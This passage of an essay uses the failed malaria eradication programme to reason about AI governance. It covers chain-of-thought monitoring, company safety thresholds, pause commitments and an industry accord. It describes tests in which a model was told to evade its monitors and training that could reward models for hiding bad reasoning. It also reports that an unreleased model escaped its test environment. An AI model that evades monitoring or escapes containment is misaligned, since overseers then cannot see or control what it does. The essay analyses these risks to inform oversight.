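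The Baruch Plan has since become something of a standard example. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation for students of AI safety, includes extracts from Zaidi and Dafoe. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from the plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and from the later SALT arms treaties that a weak agreement can prepare the way for a stronger one. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, the blogger signoregalilei (2026) is less sure what to conclude but suspects that partial, targeted enforcement is more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

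AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* instead looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers want to record how much value people gave up in each case and why. This is useful, but it only covers cases where people held back. To learn what makes restraint work, the researchers would also need to study similar technologies that people went ahead and developed.

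None of these works uses the malaria programme, so any lesson it offers for AI is an inference. The programme might still fill a gap, because it ran into trouble after agreement was reached, over fourteen years of practical work. The Baruch Plan failed before anyone carried it out, so it mostly shows why agreement is hard to reach.

### A safeguard that wears out

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought. Developers monitor it to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described this safeguard as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

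In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it stays more reliably within the limits people set for it. The evidence that its reasoning is harder to monitor comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Those tests show what Astra can do, which may be quite different from what it usually does.

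In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the flagging depended on the chain of thought, part of that fall could be due to weaker monitoring. Malaria services had the same problem, because fewer recorded cases could mean that there was less malaria or that workers were searching less well for it. Astra also did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, so its behaviour probably did improve, but it is uncertain by how much.

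DDT lost its effect partly because spraying houses favoured resistant mosquitoes, and partly because farmers sprayed their crops for reasons unrelated to malaria. Both pressures have rough counterparts in AI. For example, if a company trained a model to avoid any reasoning that its monitors flag, the training would reward models that behave well, but also models that behave badly without revealing it in their written reasoning.

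Commercial pressure is more like the insecticide sprayed on cotton fields, which helped make malaria mosquitoes resistant. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses an efficient design, the looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers of the network several times. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

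The parallel with WHO's reliance on spraying is only partial, though. OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also isolates its systems, encrypts stored models and tests alignment before staff may use a new model. In August OpenAI called its security controls "defense in depth". It has concluded from the Astra results that it needs ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. The malaria planners had no comparable response ready when mosquitoes began to survive the spraying.

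Adding a second check helps less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose one check misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and another misses 20 percent. If their failures are unrelated, only 2 percent get past both. If both checks read the same chain of thought, the second may miss everything the first misses, and 10 percent get through. Draining a marsh helped against mosquitoes that avoided sprayed walls, since drainage worked whether or not the mosquitoes landed on them.

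### Thresholds that companies judge for themselves

Ceylon stopped spraying after it had met WHO's conditions, but a district could meet them while malaria spread in hamlets that nobody had tested. AI companies also have thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would need at each.

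Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic itself acknowledged this weakness. A malaria manager, by contrast, had an incentive to declare that he had met the threshold, because he could then stop spraying. But in both cases the people who took the measurement also had to face the consequences of an unwelcome result.

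Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and changed its thresholds for models that can do AI research. The lower of the old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic was to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It no longer commits Anthropic to the written explanation, although the company recommends a similar one for the whole industry.

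WHO's experts had made their limit stricter after learning from real failures, but AI companies would have to choose a sensible threshold for catastrophic risks before the first catastrophe.

Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks, ways to get around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company had compared its automated system with the results of reward programmes that tested its safeguards against biological weapons. The comparison may be sound, but it would omit any jailbreak that neither side found, just as a district's malaria figures omitted untested hamlets.

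On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Organisations can compare perplexity scores, just as they can compare malaria cases per 1,000 people, but the scores don't show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI therefore suggests that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI found that monitoring had become harder with Astra but still considered the model fit for release.

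Outside measurement would help. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances. This has begun to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have nearly the same access as employees.

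### Promises under competition

The February revision also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had already weakened the promise once. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the commitment as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe the company broke its word.

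Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now promises a report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. WHO's secretariat similarly concluded in 1975 that keeping global eradication as the official objective had been a mistake.

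But the malaria programme also shows that support can fall away after an honest retreat. Once the Assembly accepted control in 1969, UNICEF and other partners moved their support elsewhere. Eleven other AI companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's February revision as an excuse to weaken their own. A company can quickly rewrite its own policy, though not the laws in California, New York and the European Union that also draw on these frameworks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, or about one every five weeks since February. Frequent revision makes a promise less useful to anyone who has to rely on it, but it is not a fault in itself, since the malaria plan changed too little.

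Nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Amodei announced in his November essay that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and related work, and that Anthropic will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January.

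A company can therefore pause without a written promise to do so. But Anthropic's six-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause its old policy implied, and the company can end it whenever it likes. Anthropic has also been publicly traded since 19 November, and its shareholders may come to play the part that finance ministers played for malaria services. So far they have not punished caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. OpenAI, however, says that its own pause in September did hurt its competitive position.

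### One government and six companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing.

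On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

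The arrangement resembles the 1955 compromise, which left each government to run its own malaria campaign. Each AI company now chooses its own auditor and can leave without a legal penalty. If one did, the others would have the same reason to follow that Anthropic gave in February.

The malaria programme suffered when the United States stopped paying into WHO's fund in 1963. Money is less of a problem for the AI Responsibility Accord, because the AI companies pay for their own controls. The accord depends more on the continued interest of one administration, whose policy has already changed direction. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release. By the end of September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction", towards corporate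 self-policing. A new federal task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February, so policy could change again.

Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to govern the overall pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will publish a policy framework on pace by that date. Legislation would make the rules less dependent on goodwill, but somebody would still have to enforce them. In 2025, Congress kept funding malaria work while the administration dissolved the agency that spent the money.

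### What happens when a pause ends

A malaria campaign that stops halfway can leave people more vulnerable than before, because they have lost their immunity. Some opponents of a pause on AI argue that it could backfire in a similar way. If governments stopped only the largest training runs, they say, companies would keep collecting chips and improving their methods, and could train a far more capable model all at once when the pause ended.

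Suppose the largest training run companies can carry out grows fourfold each year. The table compares the runs that would take place, with the starting size set to 1.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Largest step in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4-fold |
| Two-year pause, then no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 64-fold |
| Two-year pause, then at most fourfold growth a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |

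The second row is an extreme case, since companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large runs. Even in that case, AI never becomes more capable than it would have been without a pause. The danger is a sudden jump in capability, which would give people no time to learn from the models in between. Similarly, malaria that only returns to its old level can still kill more people than before.

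But immunity fades when people stop catching malaria, whereas knowledge about AI safety can grow during a pause. Supporters of a pause count on this growth. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists among the benefits more time for safety research, philosophy, training new researchers and working out good policy. Opponents reply that researchers learn most from the newest models, which they wouldn't have during a pause.

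The pauses of 2026 offer a little evidence for both sides. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model had escaped from its isolated test environment. Anthropic has moved engineers to safety too. But Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, as opponents of a pause predict. These were short pauses at single companies, so we can infer little from them about a worldwide pause of several years.

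Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He wants companies to go more slowly and compete to set good examples. Setting an example works best for a leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the example doesn't justify the speedup if even the best company's safety standards are far too low.

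Others doubt that AI is dangerous. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls that in 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humans surviving to the end of the century, and that Paul Ehrlich predicted famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster, but it can't show that a particular warning is wrong. The malaria planners made the opposite mistake of being too confident of success.

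The old dispute over immunity also weakens the case against any pause. Withholding DDT to preserve immunity meant letting many small children die, and refusing a pause to avoid a later jump likewise means accepting whatever risk the next models bring. The malaria record gives more support to a narrower demand, that people decide how a pause will end before they start it. BMJ's *We're succeeding in our fight against malaria* (2019) makes this argument about malaria campaigns, because they always end and many end in failure. Graboyes and Alidina use rebound malaria to show the practical and moral problems of ignoring this history. In the table, a limit on growth after the pause eliminates the jump, if governments can enforce it.

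### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest single reason the malaria programme failed was that nobody had a method that worked in the most malarious parts of Africa. Efforts to stop dangerous AI face no close equivalent to this problem. No law could stop mosquitoes from biting people, but a government can forbid people to build AI, and new models would stop appearing if the people who build them stopped.

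The difficulty with dangerous AI is getting people to stop building it, because companies and governments expect wealth and power from it, whereas hardly anyone wanted to keep malaria. The malaria case offers little guidance on overcoming these motives. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear technology was in the 1940s: private companies lead its development, more people can afford to take part, inspectors would find it harder to check, and its military value has no obvious limit. AI models themselves may also become able to work around safeguards, and could do so much faster than mosquitoes evolve resistance.

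A country can eliminate malaria on its own and benefit even if others do nothing, because imported cases seldom spread in the countries that have succeeded. Banning dangerous AI does not protect a country in the same way, because a system built abroad could still attack its computers or help someone make a weapon. The ban might even move the work to less careful developers, as Anthropic argued about pausing alone. The gradual, region-by-region approach that now works for malaria is therefore poorly suited to AI. The Baruch Plan is probably a better precedent here, since it dealt with a weapon that threatened every country wherever it was built.

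For the same reason, partial success may be worth less than it was against malaria. How much less depends on how the risk arises. If ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent a year, and stopping nine of them cuts it to 2 percent. But stopping nine may only delay the catastrophe if their staff and customers move to the tenth, or if every developer's systems become uncontrollable at about the same level of capability.

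Malaria workers could also try again, as they did in Sri Lanka. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they would not get a second attempt. This makes learning from failures in other fields more important, but it also means the most important claims about AI, unlike those about DDT, can't be tested by letting some campaigns fail and comparing the results.
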